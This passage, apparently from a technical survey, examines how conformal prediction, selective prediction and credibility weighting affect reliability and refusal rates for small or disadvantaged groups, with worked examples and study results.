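The separate thresholds did so badly because Zhong and colleagues considered infinite intervals useless to a doctor and used the largest available score wherever the rule required an infinite interval. Coverage with $n$ cases is then $n/(n+1)$, or 75% for three cases, and the observed figures followed this formula closely. The substitution also removed the warning that a group had too few cases. In the second study, people with severe dementia had the least reliable predictions, yet their intervals shrank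 to a fifth of the usual width and covered only 77% of visits.

The repaired method keeps a separate threshold for each group but bases it on more scores. The researchers had divided the patients into ten parts and trained the model ten times, so they could pool each version's errors on the patients it had not been trained on. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group from 17 to 78. Where a group's threshold was below the population's, they also raised it to the population level. They did not shrink higher thresholds towards that level, because this would have lowered the thresholds of the groups with the largest errors.

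With these changes, 91% of the high-risk groups reached the target, at a median width of 1.2. The method by Gibbs and colleagues had nearly the same coverage, but its intervals for the clinical groups were wider. For one model at the 95% target, they were 1.7 times the pooled width, compared with 1.4. Pooled scores have a weaker formal guarantee than ordinary split prediction, roughly 80% coverage for a 90% target, but the observed coverage was much higher.

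Coverage was still too low for patients with two risk factors. For carriers of the risk gene who also had a severe dementia rating, a single threshold covered 64% of visits at the 90% target, and separate thresholds by gene raised this to 73%. Calibrating on the combination of gene and rating left about 12 cases to calibrate with, and at the 95% target the repaired method reached only 91%.

### Learning which cases are alike

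The audit's repairs need a list of groups and a label for each patient. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) try to do without either. Their method looks for cases on which the model makes errors of similar size, whether or not the patients have anything else in common.

It learns a small number of typical score distributions, $F_1, \dots, F_K$, and a set of weights for each case $x$ that add up to 1. The estimated distribution of scores for that case is the mixture

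$$\hat F(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,F_k(s).$$

The method then replaces each score with its percentile in this mixture. An error of 60 mg/dL might be at the 97th percentile for one patient and the 80th for another whose blood sugar is harder to predict. Ordinary split conformal prediction then sets the threshold using these percentiles, so the second patient gets a wider interval. The method is called "stochastic" because the network computes the weights by averaging over random draws that represent uncertainty about where a case belongs.

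Overall coverage of $1-\alpha$ holds even if the mixture is badly wrong. For a group $G$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\Delta_G$, where $\Delta_G$ is the largest gap between the group's cumulative distribution of percentiles and the population's. A developer needs data from the group to estimate that gap, so a group with hardly any data has no useful guarantee of its own.

The table compares the method with two alternatives on four datasets, at a coverage target of 90%. The first figure is the average distance between the groups' coverage and the target, in percentage points, and the second is the average number of labels in a prediction set.

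| Data | One threshold for all | Joint protection of all attributes | Stochastic grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heart diagnoses | 14.5; 2.3 | 6.0; 3.3 | 4.2; 2.2 |
| Nursery admissions | 20.4; 2.2 | 15.5; 2.9 | 11.8; 1.1 |
| Hospital records | 27.1; 1.2 | 19.7; 2.8 | 0.8; 1.1 |
| Breast tissue images | 15.7; 2.9 | 11.6; 3.9 | 6.2; 2.2 |

Protecting all attributes jointly produced prediction sets for the tissue images that contained nearly all four possible labels, which would amount to a warning on almost every case. Stochastic grouping came closer to the target with smaller sets. Another recent method did slightly better on the hospital records, coming within 0.5 points of the target.

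But the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. On the nursery data, the single threshold's overall coverage averaged only 84% over 20 runs, which should hardly ever happen if calibration and test cases are exchangeable. For the tissue images, the groups were the diagnoses, because the data included no information about the patients. On the nursery data, groups were still almost 12 points from the target on average. The weights depend only on the model's inputs, so the method can't adjust for a decisive fact missing from them.

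### Conformal credibility

Conformal prediction also gives a number that signals an unusual input, and by an unlucky coincidence its name is credibility. It comes from writing the method in terms of p-values. For each candidate label $y$, the p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the candidate's own, counting the candidate itself:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}.$$

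A low p-value for a label means the case, if given that label, would fit worse than nearly all the calibration cases. The prediction set contains the labels with p-values above $\alpha$. Conformal credibility is the largest p-value among the labels, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) equivalently defines it as the smallest $\alpha$ at which the set is empty. A companion measure, conformal confidence, is 1 minus the second-largest p-value. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) traces it to work published in 1999.

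The two measures separate ambiguous inputs from strange ones. Suppose a drawing gets p-values of 0.40 for "hog", 0.35 for "comic book", and near zero for other labels. Credibility is 0.40, so the drawing is ordinary enough, but confidence is only 0.65. A photograph of something absent from the training data might get 0.02 for "hog" and 0.01 for everything else. Confidence is then 0.99 because every other label is nearly ruled out, but credibility is only 0.02 because "hog" also fits very badly. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) advises scepticism about such predictions and uses low credibility to detect outliers. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) uses credibility to decide when a classifier should withhold a prediction.

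*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) explains that the true label's p-value is at or below $\alpha$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Credibility is never lower than that p-value, so if a warning is given whenever credibility is 5% or lower, it will be a false alarm for at most 5% of cases like those in the calibration set. The rate of missed warnings has no such limit. If the score depends only on the model's probabilities, a toy hog that the model confidently labels "hog" gets a low score and high credibility. A score that measures the distance to the training cases would be more likely to flag it.

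Unlike $Z$, which depends on the size of the record, conformal credibility depends on the individual case. A new user with a routine question has $Z = 0$ but may have high conformal credibility. Someone from a group with 405 audited answers has $Z = 0.9$, but a very unusual question from that person can have a conformal credibility of 0.01. Neither number is an error rate, and both can be high even when the model gets a fifth of a well-audited group's routine questions wrong.

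Small groups also limit conformal credibility. With $n$ calibration cases, the lowest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For a group with 15 cases that is 6.25%, so a 5% threshold would never trigger a warning. Calibrating on the whole population avoids this problem, but a group's ordinary inputs may then trigger warnings just because the calibration set contains few like them. This could happen to speakers of African American English if the score were perplexity.

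## Selective prediction and who is refused an answer

For a hard case, a conformal method gives a larger set of possible answers, whereas selective prediction can withhold the answer. The developer chooses a confidence score and a threshold, and the model abstains on cases that score below the threshold. Those cases go to a person or stay unanswered.

The answer rate is the share of cases the model answers, and the selective error is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually the selective error too.

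Suppose a model gets 20 of a group's 100 questions wrong. It is at least 90% confident in 70 of its answers, 5 of which are wrong, and less confident in the other 30, 15 of which are wrong. With a 90% confidence threshold, the answer rate is 70% and the selective error is 5/70, or about 7%, down from 20%, but the group loses 15 correct answers. A group-level warning would have applied to all 100 answers or none.

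### Chow's rule

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the theory of abstention to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to trade errors against refusals. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $C_r$ the cost of refusing to answer. The expected cost of answering is $(1-p)\,C_e$, so the model should answer when

$$(1-p)\,C_e \le C_r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

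If a check by a person costs \$5 and an undetected error costs \$50, the confidence threshold is 90%. Chow's rule weighs the cost of a check against the expected cost of an error for each case, whereas the cost rule for group warnings did so using a group's average error rate.

No other rule has a lower average cost if the model's confidence equals the true probability $p$. Suppose that in one group, answers with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time. Each such answer costs \$10 on average, twice the price of a check, but the model still answers. The survey data described earlier included a group with overconfidence of about this size.

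Developers can correct overconfidence by recalibration, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. But recalibration doesn't help in deciding when to abstain if wrong answers have as much confidence as right ones. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain.

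A language model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to its answer, a percentage it states in words, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. Developers can also train a model to decide when to abstain. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the apparent advantage of this training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

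### How abstention can widen the gap between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) was the first prominent warning that abstention can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. The paper used five datasets in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading clue. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube in their X-rays. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment.

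The researchers formed a group for each combination of correct label and clue and raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often did not benefit.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy in the worst group as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
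| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Medical device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% as the overall answer rate fell from 100% to 50%. In the next-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%. Abstention helped both groups but widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

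Jones and colleagues explain these patterns with the margin, which equals the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, users receive the right answers with margins of at least $\tau$ and the wrong answers with margins of $-\tau$ or lower. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group's margins at or below $m$, accuracy among the answered cases is

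$$\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

So the result for a group depends only on the two tails of its margin distribution. The table below shows this for three hypothetical groups, assuming that their margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and differ only in their mean. The threshold of 1 corresponds to 88% confidence on the scale that Jones and colleagues use for two-label tasks.

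| Error rate without abstention | Answer rate at the threshold | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 42% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |

Abstention cuts the first group's error rate to less than a sixth of what it was but only roughly halves the second group's. The second group's rate falls below the 15% tolerance, but the group loses 58% of its answers, compared with 33% for the first. In the third group, confident errors outnumber confident right answers, so abstention raises the error rate.

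Jones and colleagues proved this pattern for a wide class of symmetric margin distributions. For these distributions, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if the model is right on at least half of the group's cases, and worsens it otherwise. An error rate above 50% is rare for a whole demographic group, but less so for a narrow group defined by a misleading clue. The theorem does not cover skewed distributions such as those for Waterbirds and the X-rays, where the worst group's accuracy started above 50% and still fell at some thresholds.

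The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical model that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spread them over the groups at random. The real models did much worse for the worst group, so the confidence score itself favoured groups that already did well.

One remedy was to train the models to minimise the loss in whichever group had the highest loss, instead of the average loss. This made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. However, developers must know each training example's group to use this method, and an underrepresented group may have few examples to train on.

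Numerical predictions have the same problem. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, predicted patients' annual medical expenses and had the model abstain when the predicted variance was high. As the model answered for fewer patients, its squared error fell for women, the majority in the data, and rose for men.

They reproduced the effect in a simulation with two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. For 90% of people, outcomes vary more when $X_2$ is high, and for the other 10% they vary more when it is low. A model trained on everyone learns the majority's pattern, so it answers mainly when $X_2$ is low, where its predictions for the minority are worst. When the uncertainty estimate used only $X_1$, abstaining reduced the error in both groups, and the overall error was only slightly higher than with both inputs. An input can therefore improve the confidence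 score on average but make it misleading for a small group.

### One threshold in many languages

Commercial systems now make it easy to apply one confidence threshold to all users. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three services that return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. They gave the services 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and asked what the user wanted. For the request "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the correct option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. With a threshold of 0.9, only the English speaker would get an automatic response.

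| Service | Answer rate, English | Answer rate, Swahili | Answer rate, Javanese | Highest selective error in any language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.2% |

Selective error was low in every language, so an audit of errors alone would find little wrong. The main harm was that services withheld correct answers. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person even though the model's answer was right, compared with 22% of English ones. Among requests that a service got right in both languages, it answered the English version 8.6–11.7 percentage points more often on average.

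Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close the gap with English in tests by Yao and colleagues. With each threshold chosen for a 5% selective error, the answer rate for English was still 17–19 points above the average of the other languages. Translating requests into English before classifying them worked better. At the common threshold of 0.9, it cut the gap in correctly answered requests to 0.8–1.4 points. With separate thresholds at 5% error, English still led by 7–14 points.

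Most of these requests were originally written in English, which could have favoured English. But in a smaller test, with requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, the services still answered the English translations more often than the originals. Among requests they got right in both versions, the gap was 25–33 points.

Some models also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones in African languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open-weight models up to 500 exam questions in English and the same questions in 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average.

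Lower accuracy explains part of this. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of the English questions correctly but only 34% of the African-language ones. Even if it had perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it could have answered at most 49% (34/69) of the African-language questions at its English error rate, but it answered only 5%. Perfect separation would have allowed an average of 51% across the seven models.

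Recalibration made the African-language confidence levels much more accurate but left the 7.6% almost unchanged, because it does not change which answers have the highest confidence. Larger models did not close the gap either. Accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

Grimbly does not establish whether the models' confidence was a weaker guide to correctness in African languages or the questions were harder for them in those languages. The gap in AUROC nearly disappeared when the comparison used only the hardest English questions, on which accuracy was as low as in the African languages. The distinction matters for improving the models, but someone who needs an answer in Wolof faces the same refusals either way. All seven models have at most 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the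 leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures will differ for those models. The questions were also translations from English.

### Refusals that distort a test

Abstention can also make a model look more accurate than its competitors. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race or ethnicity of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Haiku gave a usable answer for half of them and was right on 89.3% of those. An ordinary name classifier that labelled every voter was right on 78.5% overall but on 90.0% of the voters Haiku had labelled, because Haiku had mostly answered the easier cases.

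Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly because of this, its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. Some of the missing labels were outright refusals, which can come from safety training as well as uncertainty about a name. So a refusal doesn't always mean the model would have been wrong.

The same selection can affect the records used in credibility weighting. If a group's 15 audited answers all come from questions the model did not refuse, they measure the group's selective error, but not how often the model would be wrong on the questions it refused or how many people it refused.

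### Adding atypicality to confidence

Because models are more overconfident about atypical inputs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust a model's confidence using their atypicality score $a(x)$. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for label $y$, the corrected probability is proportional to

$$P(y \mid x)^{\,\psi(a(x))}\; q(y)^{\,1-\psi(a(x))},$$

where $q(y)$ is a general score for the label, which they estimate from labelled calibration data. The weight $\psi$ is larger for typical inputs. On a logarithmic scale this is a weighted average, with the model's output in place of a group's own record and $q$ in place of the complement. But $\psi$, unlike $Z$, depends on how unusual the input is.

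Suppose a model gives two labels probabilities of 90% and 10%, $q$ gives the labels equal probabilities, and $\psi$ is 0.5 because the input is unusual. The corrected probabilities are in the ratio $\sqrt{0.9}:\sqrt{0.1}$, or 3 to 1, so confidence falls to 75%. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the model now abstains.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the correction on photographs of skin conditions from people with different skin tones. Without using skin-tone labels, it raised accuracy in the worst group to 69%. Ordinary recalibration, and even separate recalibration for each skin tone, reached only 63% in their best group. The correction also improved the calibration of a small language model, Alpaca 7B, on three text-classification tasks. Part of the gain in accuracy must come from the label scores $q$, because changing how confident the model is can't by itself change which label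 comes first.

The correction can change which cases have the highest confidence, so it could succeed where Grimbly's recalibration failed. But it does this mainly by lowering confidence for atypical inputs, so with a fixed threshold, people with unusual cases would get fewer wrong answers but be refused an answer more often. The skin study measured accuracy and calibration but did not report how often each group would be refused.

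Later work, such as *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, continues to combine the two signals. But a typicality signal can also do harm, as Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) show in *The Margin Knows the Background*, a study of models that match images with text. They split the models' scores for the two best-matching labels into a difference and an average. The difference, a common measure of confidence, reflects how clearly one label beats the other. They call the average typicality, because it reflects how well the image matches the labels overall.

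They first used the difference alone on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With a threshold meant to give an overall answer rate of 80%, the answer rate in the least-answered group was 13–22 points below the overall rate, depending on the model. Changing only the background changed the confidence, so the models abstained partly because a bird was in an unexpected place. In a version of the test with simpler labels, lowering the target answer rate from 90% to 70% reduced one model's overall error from 37% to 35% but raised error in the worst group from 73% to 79%. Jones and colleagues would predict this pattern for a group with an error rate above 50%.

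Using the highest label score instead, which combines typicality with the difference, narrowed the gap in answer rates to 4–6 points but raised the overall error by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, it raised the overall error by about 4 points and the error in the worst setting by 5–7 points. For one model, a partly random score would have done at least as well on both the gap and the overall error. The groups were backgrounds and settings rather than people, but a developer could use the same comparison to check whether more even answer rates are worth the extra errors.

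### How many answers a guarantee needs

A developer may want to guarantee that the selective error in a particular group is below 15%, using only that group's data. If the true rate were exactly 15%, $n$ answers would all be right with probability $0.85^n$. To rule this out with 95% statistical confidence, the developer needs

$$0.85^n \le 0.05,$$

which requires at least 19 answers without a mistake, four more than the group in the running example has. With one mistake the minimum is 30 answers, and with three it is 50.

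The beta distribution used earlier gave a group with 15 right answers out of 15 only a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, largely because it assumes that the group resembles the others. Certification does not rely on that assumption, so it needs more answers.

In practice, auditors would need more than 19 labelled cases. Only questions the model answers count towards the 19, so at the 42% answer rate in the earlier example, they would need about 45. Nineteen answers are also the fewest that can pass, and only if all of them are correct. If the model's true selective error for a group were 8%, well within the tolerance, it would answer 19 questions without a mistake only about one time in five.

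The developer also has to choose the threshold. If they test 50 possible thresholds on the same data, a simple correction for the repeated tests raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 19 to 43. Testing the thresholds in order from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure, avoids this increase. Yao and colleagues tried this method with a limit of 5% error and 90% confidence, which requires at least 45 answers without a mistake. With 150 labelled requests per language, they could certify a threshold for 2–30% of the combinations of language and random data split, depending on the service. With 500, the range was 18–87%. Without certification, thresholds chosen to meet the 5% limit exceeded it on new data about half the time.

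*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which sets certified error limits by group, warns that a group with a higher error rate will always get fewer answers under the same limit.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) requires evidence to abstain rather than to answer. For a yes-or-no prediction, its method abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both answers for a subgroup. Small subgroups seldom have that much evidence, so they would rarely be refused an answer, but they would get many answers that nobody has shown to be reliable, which is the risk that certification is meant to prevent.

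### What a refusal costs

The threshold in Chow's rule depends on what is counted in the cost of a refusal. The \$5 in the example covers the check but not the harm to the person who has to wait. If the delay costs that person another \$5, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. If nobody is available to take the case, the person loses the service altogether. Yao and colleagues did not measure waiting times or what happened after a request went to a person, and in most of the studies above the analysis likewise ends when the model abstains.

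The person who takes over may also make a worse decision than the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in two hypothetical cases under UK law, a lender deciding on loans and a judge considering the risk of reoffending. It compares abstention, which hides an uncertain prediction from the decision-maker, with "selective friction", which shows the prediction with a yellow flag. The warnings in earlier sections are a form of selective friction.

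The case for abstention is that people often follow wrong recommendations. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who made treatment decisions without AI, with inaccurate predictions, or with a notice that the model had abstained. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced their harmful effect overall but led to more false negatives, where clinicians miss a condition that is present. People therefore don't simply decide as they would have without AI when a model abstains.

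Sargeant and colleagues favour friction over abstention on legal grounds, because abstention creates two procedures. An applicant might have to wait for a loan officer, whose judgment may vary, because the model had less data on their group, while another applicant who is equally likely to repay gets a quick decision with the model's help. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Friction is easier to defend because everyone goes through the same procedure and the decision-maker keeps the prediction, and having friction as an alternative makes abstention harder to justify.

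But a flag can make the decision worse. If a model predicts that an applicant will repay but flags the prediction as uncertain, a prejudiced lender may use the flag as a reason to refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. A busy lender may also ignore the flag, especially if it appears often. Sargeant and colleagues' analysis is legal and includes no experiment, so it doesn't show whether friction leads to better decisions than abstention. They recommend recording each flag, whether the decision-maker followed the prediction, and why. Such records could show whether flags lead to more refusals in some groups, though it would take a long time to collect enough of them for a small group.

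The legal argument may also depend on what triggers the flag. UK law almost never allows a defendant to justify direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty has many causes besides group membership. That reasoning would be weaker for a flag based on an ethnic group's estimated error rate, which would appear on every member's application because of their ethnicity. A lender using credibility weighting would face less legal risk if it defined groups by the kind of application or the completeness of a credit history.

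## Using credibility weights inside conformal and selective methods

Developers can combine credibility weighting with a conformal or selective method by putting a credibility weight into the score that ranks cases, the threshold for that score, or the rule for groups too small to have their own threshold. The choice matters because a conformal guarantee depends on the new case being equally likely to take any position in the ranking. Shrinkage in the score can preserve this property, but averaging two thresholds does not.

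### Shrinkage in the score

A conformal method can use almost any score that treats the new case and the known cases alike. A bad score makes the intervals wider than necessary, but it doesn't make the new case more likely to rank among the worst. The score can therefore include a credibility estimate even if $k$ or the population mean is badly wrong. In *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, Deliu and Liseo (2025) make the same point about Bayesian models in general. Coverage holds whatever the model or prior, and a good prior makes the intervals narrower.

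*Conformal Prediction Credibility Intervals* (Hong, 2023) applies conformal prediction to the actuaries' credibility estimate. That estimate is a single number, so an insurer can't tell from it how far away the next outcome may be. A Bayesian interval would show this, but it often takes heavy computation, and more data may not correct it if its model is wrong. Hong's interval always contains the credibility estimate, is simple to compute and has the chosen coverage at any sample size.

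Bersson and Hoff developed a method of this kind for many small groups, to remedy Bayesian intervals that miss the true value in outlying groups. The method takes four steps to decide whether a candidate value $y$ belongs in the interval for a group's next outcome.

1. It adds $y$ to the group's $n$ known outcomes, as if someone had observed it.
2. It blends these $n+1$ values with the population mean $\mu$ to get a centre, $(\text{sum of known outcomes} + y + k\mu)/(n+1+k)$.
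3. It measures how far each of the $n+1$ values lies from that centre.
4. It keeps $y$ if the share of values at least as far out as $y$, counting $y$ itself, is greater than $\alpha$.

The centre is Bühlmann's estimate with one extra observation. In the blood-sugar example, $k$ was 4 and the model was right on average across patients, so $\mu$ is zero for the model's errors. The table shows the method applied to two patients with four recorded meals each. Each of the second patient's errors is 30 mg/dL higher than the first patient's corresponding error. Coverage is 80%, the highest that four cases allow with a finite interval.

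| Errors on four meals (mg/dL) | Interval without shrinkage | Interval with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −10, 10, 20 | −33 to 33 | −26 to 26 |
| 10, 20, 40, 50 | −3 to 63 | −30 to 50 |

Shrinkage narrows the interval from 67 to 51 mg/dL for the first patient and widens it to 80 for the second. The second patient's centre moves towards zero, which leaves the largest recorded error, 50, far from it. Values equally far from the centre on the other side are then no more unusual than 50, so the interval has to include them. The method keeps its coverage for an outlying patient by widening the interval, which can at least serve as a warning.

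The guarantee holds for each group separately as long as the method does not estimate $\mu$ and $k$ from that group's own known outcomes. Those estimates would then use every outcome in the group except the new one. Bersson and Hoff therefore estimate both from the other groups alone.

They tested the method on 919 household measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from Minnesota's 85 counties. Some counties had a single reading, and 46% had five or fewer. They estimated each county's $\mu$ and $k$ from the other counties' readings, the uranium in the soil and the distances between counties. In 68.3% of the counties with more than one reading, the intervals were narrower than conformal intervals without shrinkage. The intervals were wider in some of the others, as one would expect where neighbouring counties and soil uranium predict radon poorly.

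The gain from shrinkage can be modest even when the prior is exactly right. In a simulation with three observations per group and $k = 2$, the intervals were 17.6% narrower for a group whose true mean equalled the population's. The radon intervals also had low coverage targets, between 67% and 80% depending on the county, because Bersson and Hoff chose levels that such small samples could meet exactly.

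Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, tested when shrinkage in the score helps. They used a James–Stein estimate as the centre and simulated groups with 20 observations each. Coverage was about 90% with or without shrinkage. When outcomes varied as much within groups as between them, the intervals were about equally wide. Bühlmann's weight for such a group would be 0.95, leaving little weight for data from other groups. When the within-group variance was 100 times the between-group variance, the weight would be 0.17, and shrinkage consistently narrowed the intervals.

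Both methods still need at least nine cases from the group to give a finite interval at 90% coverage, however good the prior is, because the ranking uses only the group's own outcomes.

### Borrowing other groups' scores as well

Mallick and colleagues get finite intervals from fewer cases by ranking a new group's outcomes together with those of other groups. Their score blends a model trained on other groups with the average of half the new group's cases. If $m$ is the number of cases in that half, the average gets the weight

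$$\frac{m}{m + \text{number of training groups}}.$$

This looks like $Z$ with the number of training groups in place of $k$. Their income study had ten such groups, so 20 local cases gave the local average a weight of $10/20$, or one half. The weight would have been the same even if every area had had identical incomes. Mallick and colleagues call the formula a heuristic. Its quality affects only the width of the intervals, provided the method applies the same formula to every group in the ranking.

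Their simulations compare the two uses of local data. With no local cases, the 90% intervals averaged 34 units wide. With 20 local cases used only to help set the threshold, the average fell to 27. When half of those cases went into the score instead, it fell to 14, and coverage stayed close to 90%. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the prediction. However, the simulated groups differed a great deal, which makes local averages unusually valuable.

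With credibility weights, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over groups. For a group with fewer than nine cases, a developer who wants 90% coverage has to accept either that weaker guarantee or an infinite interval.

### An interval for the error rate itself

All of these intervals predict a single new outcome. That suits a model that predicts amounts, but an audit marks each output as right or wrong, and the auditor wants to know the group's true error rate. Nobody observes true error rates, so the auditor seems to have no data for calibrating an interval for them.

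Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, found a way round this. Let $\theta$ be a group's true rate, $f$ a regression's prediction of it, and $y$ the direct estimate, which differs from $\theta$ by a chance error $e$. The gap between the two estimates, which an auditor can compute, is

$$y - f = (\theta - f) + e.$$

The distance from the midpoint of the two estimates to the truth, which nobody can compute, is

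$$\theta - \frac{y+f}{2} = \frac{(\theta - f) - e}{2}.$$

If a chance error $e$ is as likely as $-e$, the unknown distance has the same distribution as half the observed gap. The auditor can collect half-gaps from other groups, choose a threshold in the usual conformal way, and use it as the half-width of an interval around the midpoint.

The trick works only if the group's own record gets a weight of exactly one half, because the two expressions don't match at any other weight. A group with 15 audited answers therefore gets the same blend as a group with 405. This abandons the main idea of credibility weighting, which is to give a group's own record more weight when it contains more data.

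Zhang and Tuoto applied the conformal method to the share of commuters in 164 Tuscan municipalities. Its 95% intervals averaged ±4.6 percentage points, compared with ±3.6 for direct estimates and ±2.9 for a standard shrinkage model. But in simulations based on the same data, only the conformal intervals reached the intended coverage in every setting. The shrinkage model's coverage ranged from 86% to 99%, and fell to 65–69% when the researchers calculated the chance variance with a simple formula that ignores how the survey drew its sample. The conformal method needs no variance estimate, so an auditor whose 15 answers come from only three people couldn't make the mistake of using such a formula.

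Better predictions would narrow the intervals. In the simulation with the strongest regression, the conformal intervals extended 2.3 points on either side, and the direct intervals extended 3.6.

But the coverage is again an average over groups, and the intervals are nearly the same width for every group. Small groups have the largest chance errors, so coverage is probably below average for them and above average for large groups. Observed error rates are also skewed when the true rate is near zero. If the true rate is 8%, the observed rate can be at most 8 points too low but much more than 8 points too high. This skew may matter less, because coverage fell only from 97.5% to 96.4% when Zhang and Tuoto tried a strongly skewed distribution.

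### Shrinkage in the threshold

A more obvious combination gives each group a mixture of its own conformal threshold and the population's. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* tested this on 4,591 American adults, predicting on a five-point scale whether they expected AI to have a positive or negative effect. The researchers divided people into 12 groups by ethnicity and education and used

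$$\text{threshold} = w \times \text{group's own} + (1-w) \times \text{population's}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n+50},$$

where $n$ is the group's number of calibration cases. This is $Z$ with $k = 50$, and it ranged from 0.39 to 0.88. The researchers chose 50 to match the size of their smallest groups. Their formula for the best weight implies that, with a large calibration set, the constant should be a variance divided by a squared difference, much like Bühlmann's $v/a$. The variance is that of one case's contribution to the group's threshold, and the difference is between the group's true threshold and the population's. They did not estimate it.

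The table shows results for their best predictor, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, with a 90% coverage target. "Separate thresholds" refers to the Mondrian method.

| Method | Labels per set (of 5) | Gap between best- and worst-covered groups | Lowest group's average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 3.24 | 13.5 points | 86.7% |
| Separate thresholds | 3.28 | 14.7 points | 89.7% |
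| Mixed thresholds | 3.25 | 13.3 points | 89.5% |

The researchers emphasise the gap and conclude that separate thresholds made matters worse, while mixing barely helped. But they measured the gap separately in each split of the data, where the smallest group had only about 30 test cases. Even if every group's true coverage were 90%, chance would produce a gap of roughly 10 points. The last column averages out much of this noise, and it shows that both methods nearly removed the shortfall in the worst-covered group, Black college graduates.

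Mixing did so while adding fewer labels to the prediction sets. Separate thresholds enlarged that group's sets by 0.44 labels on average, whereas the largest increase for any group under mixing was 0.16. The group has only 151 people, so its original shortfall of about 3 points could be partly due to chance.

The researchers acknowledge that a mixed threshold has no guarantee for any group. A conformal threshold's guarantee comes from its known position in the ranking of scores, and the average of two thresholds has no such position. If the population's threshold is higher than the group's own, mixing enlarges the group's prediction sets and can only raise coverage. But coverage falls when the group's own threshold is higher, which happens in the groups where the model makes the largest errors.

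The blood-sugar patients with delayed digestion show how large the effect can be. They needed a threshold of 99 mg/dL, while the population's was 50. With 15 calibration cases, the group's own threshold would typically be about 120, and its weight would be $15/65$, or 0.23. The mixed threshold is then

$$0.23 \times 120 + 0.77 \times 50 \approx 66,$$

which covers about 73% of the group instead of 90%. That is better than the 60% under the population's threshold, but it is the same failure as a blended error rate that stays below the tolerance. Using whichever of the two thresholds is higher, as in the Alzheimer's audit, would keep the guarantee.

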